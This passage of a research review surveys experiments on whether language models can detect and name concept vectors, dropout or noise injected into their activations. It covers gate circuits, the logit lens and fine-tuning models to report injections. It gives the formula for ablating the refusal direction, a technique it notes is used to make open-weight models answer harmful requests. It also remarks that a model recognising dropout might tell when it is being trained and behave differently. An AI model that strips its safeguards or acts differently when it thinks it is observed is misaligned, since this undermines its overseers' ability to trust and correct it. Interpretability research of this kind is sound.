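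They also have evidence from the logits. Even on trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without one, a rise in d of roughly 2 to 7. Injection lowered the ratio on plain questions with the answer "no," whereas general confusion would have raised it on both kinds of question. *Introspection or entropy?* measured only the final output, and by then the network has removed much of the difference. This may be one reason the two studies disagree about similar models.

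The part of the objection about naming the concept is harder to answer, because Lindsey also left the injection on while the model replied. Lindsey concedes that a model injected with a "bread" vector will naturally go on to talk about bread, and regards the initial "yes" as the interesting part. In the comments on *Introspection or entropy?*, a researcher who runs a different version of the test recommends switching the vector off before the model starts to answer. The concept is then present only in the cached activations from earlier text, so the model must draw on them to name it. This also removes much of the noise that the vector adds to the answer.

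### Asking where the thought is

Another way around the problem is to avoid yes-or-no questions. Godet had suggested asking about something unrelated to the injection's content, such as whether it came early or late in the prompt, so that any confusion would affect the possible answers equally. *Introspection via localization* (2025) carries out this idea. Godet showed a model five short sentences ("The dog barks loudly," "The cat sleeps on the couch") and injected a vector over the tokens of one of them. Godet also wrote the start of the model's reply, which said that it detected a thought in one of the sentences, and left the model to supply only the sentence number. Godet injected the same vector into each of the five sentences in turn, so a model that always gave the same number would be right one time in five.

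Models with about a billion parameters did better than that, and accuracy rose steadily with size among the models Godet tested, all of which had fewer than 32 billion. When Godet injected at layer 18 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B, the model found the sentence in 49 of 50 attempts. Godet had not expected the test to work in such small models, and wrote that the result had changed his mind considerably. He thinks small models may do badly on Lindsey's question because they are unwilling to say they detect anything, not because they can't detect it.

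*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether it had detected a thought in a given sentence. Measured relative to the model's usual preference for "no," accuracy reached 97.3% for strong injections at the first layer. The model still favored "no," however, because the injections raised its answer by 3.19 logits from a starting point of −3.96. The same injections moved its answers to factual questions almost as much, by 3.22 logits. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the yes-or-no question measures only confusion in this model.

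They then asked the same model which of ten sentences contained the thought. When they injected it at layer 2, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They also injected the vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which had the stronger thought. They ran each pair twice with the strengths swapped, so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. The model's accuracy reached 83% when the strengths were 3 and 7, and it was generally better when the strengths were further apart.

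Both abilities disappeared when Hahami and colleagues injected the vector in later layers. Using five sentences, they traced what happened after an injection at layer 2. At layer 3, attention from the last token shifted most strongly towards the altered sentence in all 32 attention heads. The answer took longer to form. When they converted each layer's activations into logits, the correct number ranked first in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Meanwhile, the injected vector faded as the network returned towards its normal state. A late injection leaves too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. They found no sign of a mechanism devoted to introspection and concluded that the model uses the same attention it uses for ordinary text.

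These results count against the view that injection only confuses the model. It is less clear whether they show introspection, because an injection also changes how the model reads the sentence. If a vector makes "The dog barks loudly" seem to be about the sea, the model could pick it out as the odd sentence without representing anything about its own state. Godet found that accuracy fell to chance when the model was asked which sentence it preferred, so the injection does not simply make the model choose the altered sentence whatever the question. But a reader who reran the test on Qwen 2.5 14B found that the model chose the altered sentence just as often when asked which was the most abstract. The vectors in that test ran from specific to general words, such as from "dog" to "animal," and may well have made the sentence seem more abstract. Godet took this result as a sign of what the model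 perceives in an injection, but it fits equally well with the model judging the sentence rather than its own state.

### Disturbances that have no meaning

A disturbance without any content would be harder to mistake for a change in what the sentence is about. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used two such disturbances. Dropout sets a random fraction of an activation's numbers to zero, and Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each number. They tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, including the recent Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-31B. All eight could identify which of several sentences had received the disturbance, often without error. The researchers also tested and ruled out the possibility that a disturbed sentence stood out because the model assigned its words lower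 probability.

They also showed the models one sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. Most models said "yes" more often as the disturbance grew stronger, though Gemma4-31B, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3.1 32B did less well. The controls are better than most. When asked whether the disturbed English sentence was in French, no model said "yes" more than 17% of the time, and six of the eight never exceeded 6.4%. The researchers also asked whether a coin they had tossed had come up heads. A model has no firm answer to this, so even a slight push towards "yes" should show up, but the answers reflected each model's own tendencies instead. The coin question is a weaker test of whether the disturbance makes a model more uncertain, because the model is already unsure of the answer.

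In the most surprising task, Fornasiere and colleagues asked models whether a disturbance was dropout or noise, without giving them any examples. Most models scored above chance overall, but only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved steadily as each disturbance grew stronger. Qwen3-32B was heavily biased towards answering "dropout" and said "noise" in only 4.4% of the cases with the weakest noise and 14.5% of those with the strongest. When the researchers renamed the options "masking" and "jitter," between which it had almost no preference, it recognised noise in up to 86.7% of cases.

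A disturbance could make a model favour one word over another for reasons unrelated to meaning. The researchers therefore ran 50 control prompts on each of the two Qwen models, for example replacing the two names with "X" and "Y." None of the controls produced the same pattern. They also gave the models labelled examples, and after a few, most models could tell the two disturbances apart, with three averaging above 75%. When the researchers swapped the labels, calling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout," the Qwen models still learned, but less well, so they seem to have started with some tendency towards the right names.

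A simple statistical test on the activations could distinguish zeros from random additions. Fornasiere and colleagues cannot explain how a model that has only read about dropout connects the word with an event in its own network. This ability matters in practice because developers sometimes use dropout during training but not afterwards, so a model that recognises it might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently then.

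## How detection works inside the network, and why naming is separate

In open-weight models, researchers can trace how a disturbance passes through the layers and affects the answer. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* for concepts injected into Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers. Following Lindsey's protocol, they injected each of 500 concepts at layer 37. The model claimed to detect an injected thought on 38% of injection trials and on none of the trials without an injection.

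Detection rates varied widely around the average. Gemma detected garlic every time and chocolate 99% of the time, but never silk, mirrors or irony. Macar and colleagues tested whether vectors like garlic's simply point in a direction that makes the model say "yes." They took pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions (for example, garlic minus chocolate, then chocolate minus garlic). If a single direction were responsible, at most one of the two opposite vectors could trigger a detection, but both did in 23.3% of the pairs.

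### From the injection to the word "yes"

Each transformer layer has attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Macar and colleagues reset the MLPs one layer at a time, replacing each MLP's output on injection trials with its average output on trials without an injection. Resetting the MLP at layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting the detection rate from 39% to 24%. Resetting a whole layer of attention hardly changed the rate.

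To look inside the MLPs, they used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP using a very large number of "features." Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as astronomical terms. They then calculated how strongly each feature pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no":

push = (feature's activation) × (feature's output direction · (u_yes − u_no))

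Here u_yes and u_no are the vectors the model uses to compute the logits for "Yes" and "No," so a feature with a negative result pushes the model towards "No." Macar and colleagues took the 200 features with the most negative results and called them gates. In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate responds just before an emphatic "no," as in "oh no" or "can't say no." In the experiment, it is most active when nothing has been injected. It becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the vector.

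When the researchers injected a concept but returned the gates to their uninjected levels, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The paper calls this ablation, although it turns the gates back up. Copying the weakened gate levels from injected trials into trials without an injection made the model claim a detection up to 25.1% of the time, so weakening the gates alone was enough to produce false reports. The 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" had no such influence, which suggests that the model says "yes" when something stops it from saying "no."

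Part of this follows from how Macar and colleagues chose the gates. They chose features that push towards "no", so turning those features up produces more "no" answers. The finding that injecting a concept turns them down is more informative.

The features that weaken the gates sit mostly in the layers just after the injection. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers, and found them by looking for features whose activation grows with the strength of the injection and whose output weakens the gates. Some are specific to a subject, such as a geology feature that responds when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and informal changes of topic. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each contributes very little. Resetting 441,000 of them reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, but resetting a small number made little difference. For six concepts studied more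 closely, resetting all the carriers that feed the top gate roughly doubled the gate's activation, which confirms that they normally suppress it.

A simplified example shows why the circuit needs two stages. Let x be how far an injection has moved the activation along some line, in either direction. Two carriers each respond to movement one way, and both reduce the gate:

c₁ = max(0, x)

c₂ = max(0, −x)

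gate = max(0, 10 − 2c₁ − 2c₂)

With no injection, x is 0 and the gate is at 10. If x is 4, the first carrier reduces the gate to 2, and if x is −4, the second does the same. With only the first carrier, the gate would stay at 10 for every negative x. The real network has many such directions, and its carriers cover some better than others. When Macar and colleagues injected "monuments," which Gemma never detected, the top gate was less suppressed than for concepts the model usually detected.

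### What base models lack

The base version of Gemma reported a detection on roughly 40% of trials, whether or not anything had been injected. Its top gate showed only a weak version of the same pattern, and no single MLP stood out. The base model has the same architecture, so if adding a large vector to a transformer automatically pushed it towards "yes," the base model should have answered "yes" more often after an injection. Gemma must therefore have acquired the circuit, or at least most of it, in post-training.

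The comparison has two weaknesses. Macar and colleagues analyzed both versions with transcoders trained on the post-trained model, which may describe the base model less well. Since the base model didn't distinguish the two kinds of trial, there was also no successful detection to trace to a particular layer.

Base models carry information about disturbances. Fornasiere and colleagues found that the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B could identify with above-chance accuracy which of two sentences they had disturbed. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of answer with the information available inside the network. They showed Olmo 3 32B nine sentences and altered one with a vector four times as long as a typical activation. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activation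 at the last token.

The released base model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time, and the probe did so 99.1% of the time. At an early checkpoint, after 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was already right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). The probe even reached 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights. An altered sentence leaves a trace at later tokens in almost any transformer, so locating the sentence is weaker evidence of introspection than the high scores suggest. The ability to report the trace developed later and remained fragile. When Rubin and colleagues injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the base model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

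Post-training may therefore add little to the trace itself. Base Gemma seems to lack a firm default of "no" that the trace can switch off.

### Reporting where the change happened

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, point out that transcoders only approximate a model and may not reflect its actual computation. They studied the model's attention heads instead. They showed a model ten labelled words and either added a concept vector at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none." They scored only its first output token, so the answer could not draw on earlier output.

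| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The scores are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and results varied widely between them. With the digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of unaltered trials. The concepts were also favourable, because Zou and colleagues had searched the models' vocabularies for the 300 that worked best.

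To find the heads responsible, the researchers copied the outputs of selected heads between runs with and without an injection. In the middle layers, they found sets of 32 heads, about 3% to 4% of each model's total, that influence whether the model reports a change at all. When they copied the outputs of these "gate heads" from an injected run into an unaltered one, the model named positions more often. When they replaced the gate heads' outputs in an injected run with those from an unaltered run, the model answered "none" more often.

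One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. From the last token, they attend to the token just after the altered word. When Zou and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the token after a different word, the model reported that word more often than any other, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

They also replaced the outputs of both sets of heads at once, for example taking the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at word 3 and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at word 7. The models then named the router heads' position 38% to 40% of the time and the gate heads' position only 3% to 5% of the time. But when the gate heads had their unaltered outputs, supplying the router heads with a location did not fully restore the reports, so a model can have the location available in a late layer and still answer "none."

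These gates differ from Macar and colleagues' gates, which are MLP features that promote "no" until something suppresses them. Unlike Zou and colleagues, Macar and colleagues found attention unimportant, probably because they injected the vector at the last token, where the answer forms, as well as at earlier ones. In Zou and colleagues' task, the change is at an earlier word, and only attention can carry information about it forward.

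The gate heads respond to some concepts much more than others. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with ones they located badly. Injecting the well-located concepts changed the keys that the heads read only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as injecting the others, but the heads' queries picked up those changes 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly, so the direction of a disturbance matters more than its size.

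When given random vectors of the same length, the models almost never identified the correct location, and they reported a position about as often as when nothing had changed. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector. This seems to conflict with the results of Fornasiere and colleagues, in which models located meaningless noise, but the tests were very different. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a whole sentence at every layer and offered only two answers. Zou and colleagues changed one word at one layer, and chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts. They also picked the most detectable concepts from an entire vocabulary, but did not select random directions for detectability. Their result shows that the detector is more sensitive to certain directions, but not that it responds to meaning.

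### Apples and other wrong guesses

Neither circuit is responsible for producing the word "bread." Lederman and Mahowald argue that the detector has no access to that word, and that a model names the concept correctly only when the injected vector makes the word a likely output.

Their first evidence comes from the models' wrong guesses. Qwen3-235B claimed a detection but named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of these guesses were "apple," followed by "dog" at 6%. "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess in Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%, although the word makes up only about 0.003% of the words in film and television subtitles.

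Part of the explanation for Qwen's preference for "apple" is that it gives the word a probability of 97% when asked simply to name a word, though only 2.4% when asked to pick a random one. Llama hardly ever says "apple" in reply to either request, and Lederman and Mahowald cannot explain why it does so after an injection. Even with "apple" excluded, both models' wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Qwen's averaged 4.06 on a five-point scale of concreteness, compared with 3.70 for the injected concepts, and Llama's were also more common words.

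If the detector passed on some of the content, wrong guesses should include near misses, such as "cake" for "bread." Lederman and Mahowald found no such pattern, but this is partly due to their grading. They told the grading model to accept any answer in the same semantic neighbourhood, so near misses would have counted as correct. The argument still holds because the models rarely named the right concept even by this generous standard.

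The second experiment replaced the model's stock "Ok" with the injected concept, so that the model seemed to have said, for example, "Bread" for no reason before the question about injected thoughts. This priming helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. In Qwen, correct naming rose by as much as 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8%, and detection by at most 11.4 points. In Llama, the largest increases were 9.3 points for naming and 7.8 for detection. When the odd word appeared without an injection, neither model ever claimed to detect one. The models evidently did not treat an out-of-place word as proof of an injected thought, but they could use it to decide what an injected thought was about.

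The third experiment stopped the injection at the end of the user's question. Qwen detected injections almost as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layers 50 to 90. This suggests that in those layers the name comes from the vector's continuing effect on the text. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping early did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. These include the layers where Lederman and Mahowald had the best evidence that Qwen was detecting its own injections instead of agreeing to any strange suggestion. For these injections, information stored during the question was enough to produce the name, but it might have done this by making the word more likely, without Qwen recognizing the word as the injected concept.

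The last experiment measured when the guesses appeared. Qwen often used its first word to say whether it detected an injection. Wrong guesses at the concept came about 12 words into the reply. Correct guesses came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that "apple" is the default answer and that the injected concept needs time to displace it. A later answer also lets the model read more of its own text, which may by then contain hints of the concept.

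### How separate naming is

Macar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining the network. To test naming alone, they prefilled the model's response with a claim of detection, as Gurnee and colleagues had. Gemma named concepts better the later the layer at which they were injected, but it detected injections best in the middle layers. Returning the gates to their uninjected levels removed about three quarters of the detections but reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming therefore relies mostly on other parts of the network, and largely on later ones.

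Detection and naming are not completely separate. Resetting the evidence carriers reduced naming further, to 38.3%, presumably because a feature for geology helps with both detecting "granite" and naming it. The early evidence in Gemma contains information about the concept, but most of it is lost at the gates, which combine the evidence into something close to a yes-or-no answer.

Gemma is also much better at naming than Qwen. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models name the concept just because the vector makes that word more likely. They showed six models that accept images a plain grey picture and injected a concept only while the model was answering. When they asked about injected thoughts, Gemma 3 27B detected the injection and gave the exact word on 31.3% of trials. When they kept the injection but asked for the first word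 that came to mind, it gave the concept on 3.3%. If the vector were simply making the word more likely, the two rates should have been closer.

Qwen3-VL-8B behaved as Lederman and Mahowald would predict. It detected 61% of the injections but detected and correctly named only 3.3%, fewer than the 8.7% it named when asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma's result is the best evidence against their account, but doesn't refute it. A request for the first word that comes to mind may have a default answer that the injection would have to overcome, as "Name a word" does for Qwen, while a question about an injected thought may have no default as strong.

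### Anomaly detection or a sense that something is off

A detector that cannot identify what it has detected might only be registering that the input is strange. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tested this by adding trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but no concept was injected. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these as injected thoughts too. At first they could choose only between an injected thought and no intervention, neither of which was quite right. But they also failed when given a third option, that the text had been manipulated. Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that its activations had been altered, while Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

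The same paper describes a hypothetical program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a certain size. Such a program would detect injections reliably without representing any of its states as its own. Gemma's circuit is more elaborate than a size check, since the length of a concept's vector hardly predicts whether the model detects it. But the circuit contains no obvious self-monitor either. Its most important gate also responds to "oh no" in ordinary prose, which suggests that the circuit reuses a general tendency to say "no".

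Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can also be introspection. In their view, detecting a change in one's own activations is introspective if the report depends on the change through an internal route and is not a direct translation of it. Their gate heads are evidence against direct translation, because location information alone did not fully restore the report. This shows that there is an additional step between the disturbance and the answer, but not that the step represents the disturbance as a thought, as Lindsey's metacognitive condition requires.

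Lederman and Mahowald think that a detector could be introspective even if it doesn't identify the content of what it detects, because something similar may happen in people. Someone can walk into a familiar room and feel that it has changed before working out that a lamp is missing. People also judge how well they have memorised something partly by how familiar it feels, without checking the memory itself. If such feelings count as introspection in people, failing to identify content does not rule out introspection in a model.

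They also compare their results with Nisbett and Wilson's account of confabulation. The answer "Apple" resembles the students' answer that Tide is the best-known detergent, since in both cases a common default replaces the real cause. The comparison works less well for detection, because nothing suggests that the students felt anything unusual, whereas Qwen often correctly reports that something has happened but misidentifies it.

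The evidence that the model detects something about itself in particular is also weaker than it first appeared. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald argued for direct access because, at some layers, Qwen reported injections in itself much more often than in another model. They withdrew the argument after finding that the question about the other model was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate fell to about the rate for the other model. A shorter question about another model restored part of the difference, but only with unusual speaker roles that make the result harder to interpret.

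Gemma's reports also depend on what else it is processing. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the grey picture with a picture of an unrelated object, detection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. When they doubled the injection strength over a grey picture, on 51% of trials Gemma correctly identified the planted concept but listed it as something it could see in the picture. A reliable monitor of one's own thoughts should not make this mistake, though a person with a vague feeling that something is wrong can.

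## Why models deny what they detect, and what training changes

Zou and colleagues found that a model can answer "none" even when the location of a disturbance is available in a late layer. A model's answers may therefore understate what its network has detected. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, measured this gap in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers.

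Their design avoids a problem with many earlier tests, in which the concept vector stayed on while the model answered. They wrote a fixed first exchange between a user and the model, and added the vector at layers 21 to 42 only while the software computed the cached activations for that exchange. They then switched the vector off, added a second message asking whether a concept had been injected, and started the model's reply with "The answer is." The model wrote nothing of its own while the vector was on, so anything it reported about the injection had to come from the cache, not from rereading its own odd text.

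When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the plain question, the model almost always said no. Across nine concepts, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. A researcher who only collected answers would need many thousands of conversations to notice the difference.

The middle layers looked very different when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read them with the logit lens. A signal appeared at about layer 48, several layers after the injection ended. The probability of "yes" on injected trials came close to 100% between layers 58 and 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. A reader commenting on the online summary of the work by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues concluded that "surface denials are a bad readout of what's really represented."

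The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one, so a "yes" found there is not an answer the model was about to give. The fading also happens in a task where there is nothing to admit. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the model knows about the injection but its last layers censor the admission.

### Measuring how much the model can tell about the concept

In that task, the model saw a numbered list of the nine concepts, which included cats, bread, love and death, and had to give the number of the injected one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated each trial with the list in five different orders. They then calculated the mutual information between the injected concept x and the chosen concept y, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

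I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of concepts. If the choice has nothing to do with the injection, P(x, y) equals P(x) · P(y), so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0 bits. If the model always picks the right concept, the total is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Each bit is equivalent to halving the number of candidates. With the plain question, the score was 0.61 bits, which is roughly like narrowing nine candidates to six. With a document explaining how a model might detect injections, it was 1.05 bits, which is like narrowing them to just over four.

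The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the reading at layer 62 identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread."

These scores rule out noise that affects every answer in the same way, but they do not show that the model recognised the concept as planted. A trace of "death" in the cache could make the model more likely to choose "death" from a list just by making the idea more available, as a recent conversation about death might. Mutual information also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that always answered "love" for bread and "bread" for love would score the same as one that named both correctly.

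Prompts that helped Qwen detect injections also tended to help it identify them (a correlation of 0.68). Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared ability. They found no significant correlation in two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Like the "yes" signal, the information about the concept peaked near layer 62 and dropped before the output. The model can pick a number from a list without admitting to having thoughts. The late fading therefore seems to be at least partly a general feature of the final layers, and a trained reluctance to claim mental states cannot fully explain it.

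### Explanations that make the model say yes

The explanatory document described how cached activations carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. When the prompt contained this document, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

The document made the model's answer depend much more on the cached trace, beyond making the model readier to say "yes." A rough check uses d, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no." Without the document, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, an increase in d of about 0.4. With the document, it raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%, an increase of about 4.4. If the document had only raised the starting probability, the injection would have brought it from 0.8% to only about 1.2%. These probabilities are averages over concepts,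 and the smallest are rounded, so the increases in d are approximate.

Injection moved answers to factual control questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but a large shift can go undetected when the answers are so certain. Answers to control questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they moved further than the answers about injection. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect on the injection question, so size alone cannot explain the concept vectors' effect.

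The explanation does not have to be true, either. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues scored each prompt by averaging the share of injected trials on which the model said "yes" and the share of untouched trials on which it said "no," so guessing scores 50%. The document scored 70% with an accurate description of the intervention and 84% with a false one saying that researchers had retrained the model's weights. A vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient also scored 84% when meaningless text replaced the document. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered the score from 75.2% to 37.9%, well below chance.

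The cache probably already held a trace of the injection, and the wording probably determined whether that trace affected the answer. If the model had instead learned from the document how to inspect its cache, a false description should have misled it and filler should have been useless. A single prompt is therefore a poor test of what a model can detect, and researchers who try 24 prompts have a good chance of finding one that gives a favorable result.

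Encouraging models to report injected thoughts can also make their reports less accurate. When Macar and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B that an injected thought might feel like a word on the tip of the tongue, both models raised more false alarms and detected fewer real injections than with the standard prompt. When the prompt understated how often injections happened and told the models to be conservative, they still detected a moderate share of injections and raised no false alarms.

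### Removing the direction behind refusals

Macar and colleagues suspected that post-training suppresses reports by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Post-trained models have a direction in their activations that is associated with refusing requests, and researchers can remove it. If r is that direction, scaled to a length of 1, the operation is

h_new = h − (h · r) r

which subtracts whatever part of the activation h points along r and leaves the rest alone. People commonly use this technique to make open-weight models answer harmful requests.

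Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials on which the model both claimed a detection and named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The initial 10.8% detection rate is lower than the 38% in Macar and colleagues' main experiment because they halved the injection strength after finding that the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. Four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

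A habit of saying "yes" alone would have raised both rates about equally, as in base Gemma. The altered model still distinguishes the two kinds of trial very well, though not necessarily better than before. In terms of d, the gap between its 63.8% detection rate and its 7.3% false-positive rate is about 3.1. If an injection had also raised d by 3.1 in the original model, its 10.8% detection rate would correspond to a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, which could easily look like zero in a modest number of trials. The results are therefore compatible with a signal of the same strength and a lower threshold for reporting it.

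On this reading, removing the refusal direction makes the model more likely to report a signal it already had, without creating or improving its ability to detect one. It also produces more false alarms.

The model named the right concept in about 43% of its detections before the change and 38% after it. These results don't settle the matter either, because the vector was still active while the model answered, and that alone makes the right name likely.

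Macar and colleagues' other intervention is harder to explain as a lower threshold. They trained a single bias vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations. It raised detection of concepts absent from the vector's training by 75 percentage points, and detection with the concept correctly named by 55 points, without increasing false positives. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it cannot carry information about whether a concept has been injected, so that information must already have been in the network. The vector may, however, have changed how later layers process that information. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of unused information than of an unused habit of self-monitoring.

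Removing the refusal direction also has effects beyond this test. Keeling (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, found that safety training makes models less inclined to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects, and less inclined to express spiritual beliefs. Removing the refusal direction reversed these effects, as did strengthening a direction associated with consciousness. The models' ability to reason about other people's beliefs did not decline. A model altered in this way may be more willing to say that it has thoughts for the same reason that it is more willing to attribute minds to natural objects. This could explain some of the extra false positives in Gemma, but not its much higher rate of "yes" answers after real injections.

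### The training that produces both the ability and the denial

Macar and colleagues looked for the stage of post-training at which a model learns to tell injected trials from untouched ones. They tested Olmo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released copies of the model from each stage. The base model gave many false positives. So did the next version, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning, or training to imitate example answers. It claimed detections more often on untouched trials than on injected ones. The model first told the two apart after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers to the same request. Its false positives then fell to about zero.

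To find out which part of DPO mattered, Macar and colleagues retrained the supervised version in several ways with 5,000 pairs and scored each result as the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Standard DPO scored 14.4 points, imitating only the better answers scored −13.5, and reversing the preferences scored −21.8. The contrast between good and bad answers therefore seems essential. The subject of the data made little difference, since removing any one kind left the ability intact and each kind alone produced it to some extent.

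Olmo did not need to be taught about its own states. A plausible explanation is that learning to make bad answers less likely gives a model a firm default of "no", which base Gemma lacks. This would explain both why the trained model usually denies what it detects and why its rare "yes" is informative.

This would also help explain why models of similar size give such different results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* likewise describes the differences among Claude models as sensitive to post-training strategies. A low detection rate can mean that a model has little internal signal or that its developers trained it to deny mental states especially firmly.

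Derek Shiller (2026) tried to separate these possibilities across a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection*, a post published in December by the research group Eleos AI. Shiller reran the existing experiments, examined the relationship between accurate reports and denials that come from a model's picture of itself as an AI, and tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. Shiller calls the overall results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the appearance of introspection and generally weaken the case for it.

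Part of this argument is about the burden of proof. Shiller assumes that we should not expect current training to produce introspection, so mundane explanations that cover most of the evidence are enough to leave the claim that models introspect unproven. A reader who finds some self-monitoring unsurprising in a network trained to predict its own kind of text would need those explanations to cover nearly all the evidence, and some results remain unexplained. A general push towards answering "yes" does not explain why opposite vectors both trigger detection in Gemma, or why a vector switched off before the question still affects the answer in Qwen.

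Shiller's point about the strongest models is more convincing. The most plausible candidates for introspection belong to companies that do not let outsiders change the models' activations. Shiller argues that, since open-weight models can produce similar results for reasons other than introspection, it is up to researchers with access to the closed models to show that theirs are different.

### Teaching a model to report

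If the information is already there, a little training might be enough to get it into the answer. Lindsey had suggested this, and Fonseca Rivera (2025) tried it on DeepSeek-7B in *Training Introspective Behavior*. Before training, the model detected 3 of 240 injections and correctly named one, "fire." It usually answered that an AI language model cannot detect thoughts.

Fonseca Rivera injected each concept only at the last token before the reply. The training data covered 40 concepts at four strengths, with five versions of the question. After an injection, the model had to write "I detect an injected thought about" and the concept. For an equal number of prompts without an injection, it had to write that it detected none. The training adjusted a set of added weights equal to 0.45% of the model's size.

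Fonseca Rivera then tested 20 new concepts, including "volcano" and "origami." The model detected 19 of the 20 at every strength. It also named 17 (85%) correctly at the lowest strength and 11 at the highest, partly because it got stuck repeating "I detect" at the highest strength. The average across strengths was 70%. Performance on the new concepts was only 7.5 percentage points worse than on the training concepts, so the model had not just memorised 40 vectors.

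The trained model also made no false claims in 60 control trials. Because these trials had no injected concept to vary, they could differ only in the wording of the question and the randomness of sampling. They are therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave in an unfamiliar conversation.

Fonseca Rivera argues that the reports meet Lindsey's conditions of accuracy, grounding and internality, but does not claim that they meet the metacognitive condition. The argument for internality is that the model announces a detection before naming the concept. But the training sentence always put the announcement first, so the model would produce that order whether or not it had registered the injection first. A better argument is that the model had written nothing when the injection took place, so the first words of its report could not have come from reading its own output.

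Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained models to locate an injection instead of naming it, using the ten-sentence task from their earlier tests. The training loss for each example was

L = −log P(i | prompt)

where i is the number of the altered sentence, so the loss is small when the model gives that number a high probability. The researchers varied the layer and strength of the injection from one example to the next.

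The smallest model, Llama 1B, benefited most. Its average accuracy across layers and strengths rose from 9.6%, about the level of guessing, to 60.6%. Larger models gained less: Llama 3B rose from 14.4% to 34.7% and Llama 8B from 16.8% to 28.3%. Both already had perfect accuracy at their best layer and strength before training, so they improved only at other settings. Llama 1B reached only 28.2% when concept vectors were always injected at the same layer during training, and 14.9% when random noise replaced the concept vectors. Training with noise did not improve the larger models.

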